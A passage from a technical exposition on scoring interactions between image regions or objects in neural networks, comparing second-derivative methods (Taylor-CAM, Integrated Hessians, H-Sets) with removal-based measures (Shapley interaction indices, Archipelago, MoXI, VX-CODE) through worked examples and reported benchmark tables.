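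Such a network can still contain strong interactions. Suppose the "stop" score is max(0, sign + car − 1), where each input is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. The score is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. But when both are present, making the car slightly fainter doesn't change the score's slope with respect to the sign. That slope changes only where sign + car = 1, which is some distance from this input.

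The usual solution is to replace ReLU with a smooth function. GELU multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Softplus is (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. The table shows the cross derivative of the "stop" score with both objects present.

| Activation | Cross derivative |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 |
| GELU | 0.24 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.20 |
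| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 |

With β = 10, the network behaves much as before, and removing the objects still gives an interaction of 0.86, but the cross derivative at the input is now close to zero. A closer approximation to the ReLU makes it even smaller, because the curvature is concentrated near the point where the ReLU switches on or off. Ranking pairs by cross derivative therefore favours those whose ReLUs happen to be near that point, which need not be the pairs with the largest joint effect.

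Lerman and colleagues trained the networks for T-NID with GELU from the start. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) introduced Integrated Hessians in *Explaining Explanations*. Their method uses Softplus, which they swap in after training without retraining the network. They rely on an earlier proof that the swap changes the outputs and first-order attributions very little. That result doesn't extend to second derivatives, which depend heavily on β, as the table shows.

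### Curvature that comes from the softmax

For classification, Lerman and colleagues rely on the final softmax to provide second derivatives, and the Relation Network code they used has ReLUs throughout g and f. This creates a serious problem that they don't discuss. If the logits are piecewise linear, all the curvature of the output comes from the softmax, which makes the output curved even when nothing inside the network interacts.

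With two possible answers, the softmax becomes the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits. Let z = x₁ + x₂. The cross derivative of p is then p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, p is 0.881 and the cross derivative is about −0.080. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 it is 0, and at x₁ = x₂ = −1 it is about +0.080. The same additive network seems to have a negative interaction, none or a positive one, depending on p.

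Removing the inputs gives nearly the same result: 0.881 − 0.731 − 0.731 + 0.5 = −0.081. The probability does contain an interaction, because a second piece of evidence adds less when the first has already made the answer likely. Ai and Norton study this case, since a logit model applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. But this kind of interaction is not evidence that the network compared two objects.

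The problem affects the ranking of pairs too. For any piecewise linear z and any two inputs u and v,

∂²p/∂u∂v = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂u · ∂z/∂v

The part that contains p is the same for every pair. Call it c, and put the formula into the simpler version of Taylor-CAM:

Sᵢⱼ = c · (Σₚ xᵢₚ ∂z/∂xᵢₚ) · (Σₘ ∂z/∂xⱼₘ)

The first bracket is a score for region i alone, and the second is one for region j alone. The pair score is their product, so the ranking adds no information beyond what two heatmaps would show.

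The two networks for the junction with two signs and two cars show the problem. The same-lane network applies a sigmoid to max(0, sign₁ + car₁ − 1) + max(0, sign₂ + car₂ − 1), and the other network does the same with the cars swapped. When all four objects are present, the sum inside each sigmoid has a slope of 1 with respect to every object. Every pair therefore has a cross derivative of −0.080 in both networks, including the pair of signs and the pair of cars, so Taylor-CAM can't distinguish the dangerous network from the safe one.

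With more than two answers, the score is a sum of several such products. Sort-of-CLEVR has ten answers, but on questions about the shape of the closest or furthest object, a trained network is likely to give nearly all the probability to "square" and "circle", so the two-answer case should be a good approximation.

It also matters whether we differentiate the probability or its logarithm. The code that Lerman and colleagues used returns log-probabilities, as does another version posted in the forum thread *A simple neural network for relational reasoning, Implementation*. Write s_b(u) for the slope of answer b's logit with respect to input u, and m(u) for the average of these slopes, weighted by the answers' probabilities. If the logits are piecewise linear, the log-probability of any answer a has the cross derivative

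∂² log pₐ/∂u∂v = −( Σ_b p_b · s_b(u) · s_b(v) − m(u) · m(v) )

The right-hand side does not contain a, so the Hessian is the same for every answer. An explanation of "circle" that uses only these second derivatives would be identical to an explanation of "square".

It isn't clear which output Lerman and colleagues differentiated. In an experiment on photographs, they replaced the average pooling in a standard classifier because it "yields no higher-order derivatives". That is true of the logits, since average pooling followed by a linear layer is linear, but not of the probabilities.

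In tests on Sort-of-CLEVR, Taylor-CAM's top pairs still often contained the objects that the question was about. A product of two single-region scores can pick out such a pair if both objects have high scores, and a region's slope can also depend on the other objects, since they help determine which ReLUs are on. But finding the right two objects this way doesn't show that the network combined them. Showing that requires second derivatives from inside the network, which in turn require a smooth activation function and the logit as the output.

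### Integrated Hessians

A smooth activation still leaves the curvature concentrated near the borders. Integrated Hessians deals with this by looking along a whole path instead of at a single point. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which explains single inputs. The user chooses a baseline x′ to represent missing information, such as a black image, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. Input i receives

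φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

An input's attribution is the change in that input from x′ to x, times the average slope of f with respect to it along the line between them. The attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Janizek and colleagues noticed that φᵢ is itself a function of x, so Integrated Gradients can explain it as well. Applying the method to φᵢ shows how much each input j contributed to the importance of input i. For two different inputs, the result is

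Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Here β is the position on the line in the second application, unrelated to the β of Softplus. At that point, φᵢ is itself an integral along a line from the baseline, with position α, so the network's input is x′ + αβ(x − x′). The factor αβ comes from the chain rule. When i and j are the same input, the formula has an extra term with the first derivative.

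Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) turn this into a general theory in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They treat attribution, like differentiation, as an operation that takes one function and returns another. Applying it twice with Integrated Gradients gives the formula for Γᵢⱼ, and applying it three times gives scores for triples. The order of i and j doesn't matter, so Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. For a model that only adds up functions of single inputs, Γᵢⱼ is zero for every pair.

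Pair scores also satisfy completeness. The scores of input i with all inputs, including itself, add up to φᵢ, and the scores of all ordered pairs add up to f(x) − f(x′). Taylor-CAM lacks this property, so its scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

Second derivatives along the path can reveal an interaction that the cross derivative at the input misses. Take the "stop" score max(0, sign + car − 1), with neither object as the baseline. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the border, sign + car = 1, halfway. With a very sharp Softplus, the sign and the car score about 0.17 in each order, while the cross derivative at the input is almost zero. Each object also scores about 0.33 with itself, and the four numbers add up to 1, the full score. Two thirds of the effect therefore goes to the objects separately, although neither has any effect alone, so completeness doesn't guarantee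 that the scores separate interactions from individual effects.

Integrated Hessians still needs a smooth activation because, in practice, the integral is computed as a sum over a limited number of points on the path. With ReLU, the second derivative is zero at almost all of these points, so the sum would miss the border that the path crosses. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues proved that a bound on the number of points needed grows with the square of Softplus's β. A sharper approximation to ReLU therefore takes more computation, while using a smoother one means explaining a network further from the original.

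Their example of why the path matters is a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is flat around all four input combinations, so the Hessian is zero at each of them. If the baseline has both inputs off, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions when both are on as when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on, because each input alone would raise the output but together they cancel out.

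Janizek and colleagues also tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with 10 inputs and 20 interacting pairs. They removed the highest-ranked interactions, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. Integrated Hessians did better than the Hessian at the input and two methods designed for neural networks. The paper is inconsistent about whether Integrated Hessians also beat an approximate Shapley interaction, which averages a pair's interaction over different subsets of the other inputs. The Shapley method is much slower, and Janizek and colleagues estimated that with 500 inputs it would need about 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples.

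Butler and colleagues fitted a model to 500 noisy examples of the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈, and the pair scores recovered its structure. The function has only one two-input term, x₅x₆, but each three-input term also makes three pairs interact. A high score for two objects can therefore come from an effect that also depends on a third. This matters for questions about the closest object, where the answer depends on every other candidate.

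These tests used text, tables of numbers and simulated data. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and more than 11 billion pairs of them, which is too many to score. The formula works equally well on the feature vectors of regions. Summing the scores between two regions' features would give one score per pair of regions and preserve completeness. The user would need a baseline for the features, and a vector of zeros may not represent an empty region.

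### H-Sets

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives to find groups of interacting pixels in images, but score the groups by other means. They argue that the Hessian is unsuitable for scoring because it underestimates interactions where the output is flat. The search has the same weakness, though, because it misses pairs whose Hessian is near zero.

H-Sets first divides the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model. It then ranks the pixels with Integrated Gradients, and the highest-ranked pixel in a segment becomes the seed of a set. The method computes the second derivative of the logit with respect to the seed and each other pixel, and adds each pixel for which this derivative exceeds 0.5. It repeats the search from the newly added pixels until the set reaches 2,000 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or 3,000 on CUB, a collection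 of bird photographs. It then continues with other segments until it has five sets.

Since H-Sets uses the logit, the softmax adds no curvature. Mehrotra and colleagues found that Softplus produced noisy patterns, so they took another smoothing formula from earlier work. As printed, it approximates the slope of ReLU instead of ReLU itself, so it presumably replaces the slope when the method differentiates. In the "stop" example, the formula with their smoothing setting gives a cross derivative of 0.001, so it is just as weak away from a border. Negative interactions also never qualify, however strong they are, because the threshold applies to the signed value.

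The printed algorithm uses the segments only to choose seeds, but according to the text, they also make pixels merge preferentially within the same segment. This difference matters for relational questions because a set that stays within one segment can't link two separate objects.

To score a set of pixels, the method moves from a baseline image to the real one and measures the slope of the logit in the direction that changes only those pixels. It averages the absolute value of the slope along the path, then repeats this for random subsets of the set. Mehrotra and colleagues present the result as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that measures the part of a group's effect that no smaller group within it accounts for. For two inputs, the dividend is the interaction defined earlier.

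The printed scoring formula, however, adds the subsets' values without subtracting any. For the network that adds 0.5 for a sign and 0.5 for a car, the slope is 0.71 for the two together and 0.5 for each alone. The sum over these subsets is 1.71, although the sign and car do not interact. The score therefore measures how much the pixels matter rather than how much they interact. It also exceeds the total rise in the output, which is 1, contrary to the paper's claim that the scores never do.

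Mehrotra and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how far the classifier's performance falls. Higher numbers are better. The table compares H-Sets with a version that starts from random seeds, with MoXI, which scores patches by their interactions, and with Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which score each pixel on its own.

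| Data and network | H-Sets | H-Sets, random seeds | Integrated Gradients | MoXI | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
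| CUB, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

H-Sets has the highest score in six of the eight rows, and DeepLift, which ignores interactions, has the highest in the other two by a clear margin. When H-Sets starts from random seeds instead of seeds chosen by single-pixel scores, it falls below Integrated Gradients on three of the four CUB networks, so much of its advantage there comes from those scores.

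The Hessian threshold hardly matters. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.8 for MobileNet on ImageNet, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. A likely reason is that so many pixels pass the threshold that the limit of 2,000 determines the size of the set. Removing the segments lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.18 for ResNet on ImageNet but made little difference to the other three ImageNet networks.

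None of these experiments removed the Hessian itself, so we can't tell whether the second derivatives add anything. A simple test would be to fill each set with the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest in the segment and see whether the ROAD score falls. The second derivatives are also slow to compute. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, while Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second.

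## Finding pairs by removing objects alone and together

Second derivatives need a smooth network, and at a single input they describe only the effects of small changes. Measuring interaction by removing objects, as for the sign and the car, avoids both problems. The network can contain any activation function, and the user needs no access to its weights. However, an accurate score can take many runs of the network, and the user has to decide what an image without an object should look like.

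### The difference of differences

Write v(S) for the network's output when only the objects in S are present. The interaction of objects i and j is then

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

This equals [v(ij) − v(j)] − [v(i) − v(none)], a difference of differences. The first bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present, and the second is the effect when j is absent.

For example, a model might be asked "Which shape is closest to the green square?" about an image with a green square G, a circle N near it and a square F farther away. The answer is "circle", and v is its logit.

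| Objects present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| G | 0 |
| N | 1 |
| F | 0 |
| G and N | 3 |
| G and F | −1 |
| N and F | 1 |
| G, N and F | 3 |

The near circle (N) alone raises the logit of "circle" by 1 because the image contains a circle. N and the green square (G) together raise it to 3. If only G and F are present, the shape closest to G is a square, so the logit falls to −1. Adding F to G and N leaves the logit at 3 because F is not the closest shape to G.

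For G and N, the difference of differences is 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2. But we computed it without F. If F stays in all four images, it is 3 − (−1) − 1 + 0 = 3, because the near circle now also has to overturn the evidence for "square". The score therefore depends on the context T, meaning the set of other objects present:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T and ij) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

| Pair | Third object absent | Third object present |
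|---|---|---|
| G and N | 2 | 3 |
| G and F | −1 | 0 |
| N and F | 0 | 1 |

The green square (G) and the near circle (N) are the top-ranked pair in both contexts, but the other two pairs swap places. In the full image, G and the far square (F) don't interact, because N already determines the answer. N and F do interact, because N cancels the effect F would otherwise have. With six objects, as in Sort-of-CLEVR, each pair has 16 contexts.

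### Three ways of averaging over contexts

The Shapley interaction index averages over all the contexts. For n objects, with t the number of objects in T, it is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T [ t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

Each context size gets the same total weight, split equally among the contexts of that size. With three objects, the result is the plain average of the two columns: 2.5 for G and N, −0.5 for G and F, and 0.5 for N and F.

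The index also equals the change in one object's Shapley value when the other object goes from always absent to always present (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*). The green square's Shapley value is 2 when the near circle is always present and −0.5 when the circle is always absent, so the difference is again 2.5.

The ordinary Shapley values are 0.83 for G, 2.33 for N and −0.17 for F. The near circle scores by far the highest, and the far square looks almost irrelevant. The far square's two interactions are larger in magnitude than its own score, but they have opposite signs and cancel out.

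The three Shapley values add up to 3, the full change in the logit. The three pair scores add up to 5.5, so the Shapley interaction index does not divide that change among the pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the index can exaggerate interactions for this reason. Suppose an output is 1 when all six objects are present and 0 otherwise. Each of the 15 pairs gets a score of 0.2, so the pair scores add up to 3, three times the actual effect.

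Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, restores the correct total. For single objects, it uses the effect of adding the object to an empty image, v(i) − v(none). For pairs, it puts the objects in a random order, computes Δᵢⱼ with T as the objects that come before both i and j, and averages over all orders. This gives

STᵢⱼ = (2/n) Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the six-object case, every pair gets 1/15 and the total is 1. The index treats effects of three or more objects as belonging to the pairs inside them, so its pair scores are still not purely about pairs.

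Faith-Shap, which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, list as another variant, starts from a different idea. It fits a simpler model to the network's outputs on all subsets of the objects. The simpler model has one number a₀ for the empty image, one aᵢ for each object and one aᵢⱼ for each pair, and the fit minimises

Σ_S w(S) · ( v(S) − a₀ − Σᵢ aᵢ − Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ )²

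The inner sums run over the objects and pairs in S. If S has s objects, its weight w(S) is (n − 1)/(C(n, s)·s·(n − s)). The fit must be exact for the empty image and the full one. The pair score is another average of Δᵢⱼ(T), with weights 6(t + 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n + 1)!. In the three-object example, the best fit differs from v by 1/6 on each of the six subsets other than the empty and full ones, because no sum of single and pair terms can reproduce an effect that needs all three objects.

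| | G | N | F | GN | GF | NF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 2.33 | −0.17 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.17 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index give the same pair scores here only because there are three objects. With six, they weight the contexts differently. The next table shows how much of each pair score comes from contexts of each size.

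| Other objects present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 33% | 27% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Faith-Shap | 14% | 23% | 26% | 23% | 14% |

Shapley-Taylor gives a third of its weight to images that contain at most the two objects in question, and only 7% to the comparison with every other object present. For a question about the closest object, this understates the competition between candidates. All three indices give each pair a single number without a direction, although Baniecki and colleagues also define directed scores.

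### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, reduce the number of runs by using only two contexts. Their method, Archipelago, computes the difference of differences once with everything else in the image present and once with everything else absent, then averages the squares of the two results. In the example, G and N score (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, and the other two pairs score 0.5 each. Squaring removes the sign, so the scores don't show that one of these two pairs has a negative interaction and the other a positive one.

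For photographs, the parts are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels found by the Quickshift algorithm. Removing a superpixel means setting its pixels to zero. With p superpixels, the method needs p² + p + 2 runs of the network, or 2,552 for 50 superpixels. Testing every subset of those 50 would take more than 10¹⁵ runs.

The shortcut fails when two objects interact only in contexts where some of the other objects are present and some are absent. Suppose a network combines the sign and the car only if a third object is present and a fourth is absent. The third object is missing when everything else is absent, and the fourth blocks the effect when everything else is present, so both differences of differences are 0. Tsang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic functions, but the interactions in those functions show up in the two contexts that the method uses, so the tests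 can't reveal this weakness.

Archipelago then merges pairs that share a superpixel into larger groups. This suits an object that covers several superpixels but is a drawback for relational questions. The green square is compared with every candidate, so merging all the strong pairs could put the whole scene into one group.

Archipelago scores a group as v(group) − v(none), which is the group's whole effect, not only the interaction between its members. G and N get 3, although N accounts for 1 by itself, and N and F get 1, all from N. On photographs, these scores separated the segments of the recognised object from other segments with an AUC of 0.919, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for locating an object, but it doesn't test whether the detected pairs are right.

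### MoXI

MoXI (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*) searches for one good set of patches instead of searching over pairs. It divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and starts with all 196 hidden. It first reveals the patch that gives the correct class the highest score, then repeatedly adds the patch that gives the highest score together with those already visible. A second version starts from the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose absence lowers the score most.

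The connection with interactions comes from rewriting the score of the next step. If B is the set already visible and b is a candidate patch, then

v(B and b) − v(none) = [v(B) − v(none)] + [v(b) − v(none)] + interaction(B, b)

The interaction here is the difference of differences with B treated as one object and no other patches present. Since the first bracket is the same for every candidate, the best b is the one with the largest sum of its own effect and its interaction with B. A patch that repeats information already visible has a negative interaction, which makes it less likely to be chosen.

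Sumiyasu and colleagues demonstrate this with images made of four handwritten digits, where the correct answer is the sum of the digits with repeats counted once. In an image with two 7s, either 7 alone adds 7 to the sum, and both together also add 7, so their interaction is 7 − 7 − 7 + 0 = −7. With two or three digits visible, MoXI's choices gave higher accuracy than choices based on single-patch effects alone.

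In the three-object example, the procedure reveals N, then G, then F. It finds the right pair, but it returns a list of patches rather than pairs with scores. It would also pick the two most useful patches from a network that only adds up each patch's separate contribution. The procedure chooses the set with the highest output, so replacing the probability with its logarithm would leave the list unchanged, even though doing so can change the size and sign of every interaction.

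The greedy search also works poorly when neither object has any effect alone. If a high "stop" score requires both a sign and a car, each patch revealed alone scores 0, so the first choice is arbitrary. The search finds the pair only after it reveals one of the two by chance.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested the lists on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, called tokens. They measured accuracy while revealing patches in each method's order (the insertion curve) and while removing them (the deletion curve). The table shows accuracy at an early point on the insertion curve and the average time per image.

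| Method | Accuracy with 4% of patches visible | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% | 0.60 |
| Shapley values | 25% | 17.9 |
| Attention rollout | 4% | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.15 |

Attention rollout scores patches by their attention weights. The Shapley values are estimates from 200 random samples. Accuracy fell to 16% after MoXI's deletion version removed 10% of the patches, but stayed at about 79% when Grad-CAM or attention rollout chose the patches to remove.

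Revealing all 196 patches takes 19,306 runs, since each step tries every remaining patch. A graphics card can process many of these runs at once. Sumiyasu and colleagues stop as soon as the classification is correct, which took a median of six steps, or about 1,160 runs. They also noticed that stopping so early can be unstable, because the correct class may have the highest score while its probability is still low, and the answer may change again as more patches appear.

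### VX-CODE

Object detectors need a different score because they output boxes as well as classes. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, take one detection from the full image and compare it with every box the detector proposes when only some patches are visible. For each proposal, they multiply the overlap of the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities, and the highest product is the score v.

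Their method, VX-CODE, uses the same greedy search but can add or remove r patches per step. With r = 2, it tries pairs of patches, so it could find the sign and the car together. Trying every pair took 768 seconds per detection. To cut this to 96 seconds, Yamauchi and colleagues consider only pairs among the 30 patches with the largest single effects at each step, and stop trying pairs after choosing 10% of the patches. The 30-patch limit can exclude some of the pairs the search is meant to find, because two patches that matter only together may both have single effects too small to make the list.

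They define the interaction of a group as its effect minus the effects of all its smaller subgroups. For two patches, this is the usual difference of differences. For three patches that each add 1 to the output, the group's effect is 3, the single patches' effects sum to 3, and the pairs' effects sum to 6. The definition therefore gives 3 − 3 − 6 = −6, although the patches don't interact. This error doesn't affect the search, which uses only v.

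The table shows average areas under the insertion and deletion curves for 1,000 detections each. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. DETR and Faster R-CNN are detectors, and MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC are collections of photographs. SSGrad-CAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM, was the best of the other methods in every row.

| Detector and data | Score | VX-CODE, r = 1 | VX-CODE, r = 3 | SSGrad-CAM++ |
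|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, MS-COCO | Insertion | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.871 |
| DETR, MS-COCO | Deletion | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.114 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO | Insertion | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO | Deletion | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.126 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | Insertion | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.813 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | Deletion | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.166 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | Insertion | 0.827 | 0.850 | 0.890 |
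| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | Deletion | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.140 |

Testing patches in groups of three instead of one at a time (r = 1) changed the scores very little. Most of the advantage over SSGrad-CAM++ was already there with r = 1, so it comes from the greedy search rather than from testing groups.

Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. For a detected aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker, while Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE highlighted only the marker. In other images, VX-CODE linked the detector's mistaking a dog for a bird to the sky, and a badly placed box around a bicycle to the rider. These explanations identify context that affects the output, but they don't show whether the detector combines the context with the object or just adds up evidence from both.

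VX-CODE can also miss distant context. If the detected box covers at most a fifth of the image, the method considers only patches whose centres lie inside the box or no further from it than a seventh of the image's width or height. This saves time when a detection depends on its surroundings, but it rules out the long-distance comparisons in questions about the furthest object.

### What exact scores cost

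Computing the exact indices requires the network's output for every subset, which means 2ⁿ runs for n parts. This is often feasible when the parts are whole objects. Six objects take 64 runs, and the ten objects of the largest CLEVR scenes take 1,024. The 36 detected objects in MuRel would take about 69 billion runs, and 196 patches would take about 10⁵⁹. Mehrotra and colleagues call Faith-Shap impractical for images because of the number of subsets, and criticise patches and superpixels as too coarse.

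For relational questions, though, coarse parts are an advantage. Two small patches of the same circle may interact strongly because the network needs both to recognise the shape, and such pairs can obscure the interaction between the circle and the green square. If the masks are correct, using one per object removes these within-object pairs and makes exact computation possible.

With more objects, we have to estimate the indices, for example by sampling random orders instead of using all of them. For Shapley-Taylor, a single order of 36 objects gives one value of Δᵢⱼ for each of the 630 pairs and takes 667 runs. Averaging over 100 orders takes about 67,000 runs, and halving the random error takes four times as many orders. The Python library shapiq implements estimators for all three indices.

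In their experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues used a different shortcut, first selecting the inputs with high Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores and then computing exact pair scores among those. This takes little computation, but it can discard an object whose interactions cancel out. In the three-object example, it would drop the far square, whose single score is only −0.17.

Other estimators assume that only a few groups of objects interact. They use the Möbius transform, which writes v as a sum of terms that each belong to one group:

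m(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(s − t) v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself, and s and t are the sizes of S and T. These terms are the Harsanyi dividends that H-Sets is designed to estimate. In the example, only four of the eight are nonzero: 1 for N, 2 for GN, −1 for GF and 1 for all three objects. All the pair indices can be computed from these terms. For instance, the Shapley interaction index of G and N is the GN term plus half of the three-way term, or 2.5. If most terms are zero and the rest involve few objects, an algorithm can recover them from far fewer than 2ⁿ runs.

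Questions about the closest object fit this assumption badly. Suppose a network correctly outputs 1 if the candidate nearest to the green square is a circle, −1 if it is a square, and 0 if there is no green square or no candidate. With five candidates, each nonempty group of them, combined with the green square, has a nonzero term. Of the 64 terms, 31 are nonzero, all equal in magnitude, including one that involves all six objects. An estimator that assumes only a few groups or only small groups have nonzero terms would therefore misdescribe this network, even though the network reasons correctly.

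### What stands in for a missing object

The choice of baseline is the main weakness of all these scores, and relational questions make it worse.

Sort-of-CLEVR contains grey squares, so covering the near circle with a grey box puts a new object next to the green square. Suppose this lowers the logit of "circle" from 0 to −3 when only the green square is left, and changes nothing else. The difference of differences for G and N then rises from 2 to 3 − (−3) − 1 + 0 = 5, and the extra 3 comes from the grey box.

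Sumiyasu and colleagues point out that a fill value can add new features as well as remove old ones. For vision transformers, they drop patches from the sequence instead of filling them. When they hid patches only from later layers, the selected patches were less informative, probably because earlier layers had already passed information from the hidden patches to the visible ones.

Dropping regions from a Relation Network isolates an object's effect less well. If an object covers 4 of the 64 regions, removing them leaves 3,600 ordered pairs instead of 4,096. The sum passed to f no longer includes the pairs between background regions and the removed ones, so the output can change even if the object was irrelevant. The remaining regions also contain traces of the object, because the convolutional layers mix neighbouring parts of the image.

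Inpainting fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the surroundings, usually generated by another model. The result looks natural, but the other model may add a new object, and different models would produce different scores. Averaging over many plausible fills makes the score depend less on any single one. For synthetic datasets, rendering the scene again without the object is better.

Removing an object can make a question invalid even if the rendering is perfect. Without the green square, "Which shape is closest to the green square?" has no correct answer, and a network trained only on valid questions was never trained on such a case. Every difference of differences that involves G includes two outputs for scenes without it. Nearly empty scenes are also outside the training data, since every Sort-of-CLEVR training image contains six objects. Shapley-Taylor depends most on the network's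 behaviour in these scenes because it gives heavy weight to the emptiest contexts. Moving an object far away instead of removing it keeps the question valid, but it measures the effect of the object's position rather than its presence.

Yamauchi and colleagues compared black patches with blurred ones and got almost identical insertion and deletion curves. This is reassuring for their overall scores but is weaker evidence about pairs. Two sets of patches can give similar curves without containing the same pairs, and a difference of differences combines four outputs, each with its own error.

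### Why deletion scores favour methods built on deletion

The insertion and deletion results for MoXI and VX-CODE are less impressive than they look because the tests measure almost exactly what the methods optimise. At each step, the deletion version of each method removes the patch that lowers the score most. The deletion test then removes the patches in the same order and measures how quickly the score or the accuracy falls. Both methods are fast approximations to an exhaustive search for the steepest curve, which would by definition get the best result on this test whether or not anything in the network interacts.

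They also get a separate list for each test, one built by insertion and one by deletion, while Grad-CAM and the other heatmap methods have to use one ranking for both. The search can also exploit the network's odd reactions to images with patches removed, because it uses the same kind of removal as the test. When eight patches out of 196 are enough for the correct answer, the search has found eight patches that trigger the class, but the network may rely on others when it processes the full image.

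Yamauchi and colleagues defend these scores as widely used and fair to all methods. They also add the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of a heatmap falls inside the object's annotated box. VX-CODE reached 95.1% with insertion and 96.5% with deletion, against 88.9% for D-RISE, the best of the other methods. This test is independent of the search, but it rewards heat on the object, so it would penalise a correct explanation that ranked the marker above the aeroplane.

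Sumiyasu and colleagues have stronger evidence from covering patches in MoXI's order with Gaussian noise or fog instead of removing them. Accuracy still fell faster than with the other methods, so the selected patches matter under kinds of damage that the search did not use. The exception was adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to mislead the network, where attention rollout did slightly better.

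None of these tests scores pairs. A more suitable test would use the single and pair scores to predict v for object subsets that were not used to compute those scores. In the three-object example, single scores alone could not predict that the far square lowers the logit when only the green square is present but has no effect when the near circle is also present.

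## How different measures split the credit within a pair

Pair measures can disagree even about a function simple enough to write down in full. Baniecki and colleagues compare them on

f = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. To connect this with the automated driver, let x₁ be a passing car, x₂ a yield sign and f the "stop" score. The car alone gives a score of 1, because a driver may slow down for it anyway. The sign alone gives 0, because both terms contain x₁. Together they give 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

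| Measure | Car by itself | Sign by itself | Car's credit due to the sign | Sign's credit due to the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 1 for the pair | (no direction) | 2 |
| Meta-attributions, from Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions, from Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
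| Meta-attributions, from gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The serial Shapley value applies the Shapley value twice, just as Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. Baniecki and colleagues proposed meta-attributions, whose values depend on which single-input method they start from.

### Leakage

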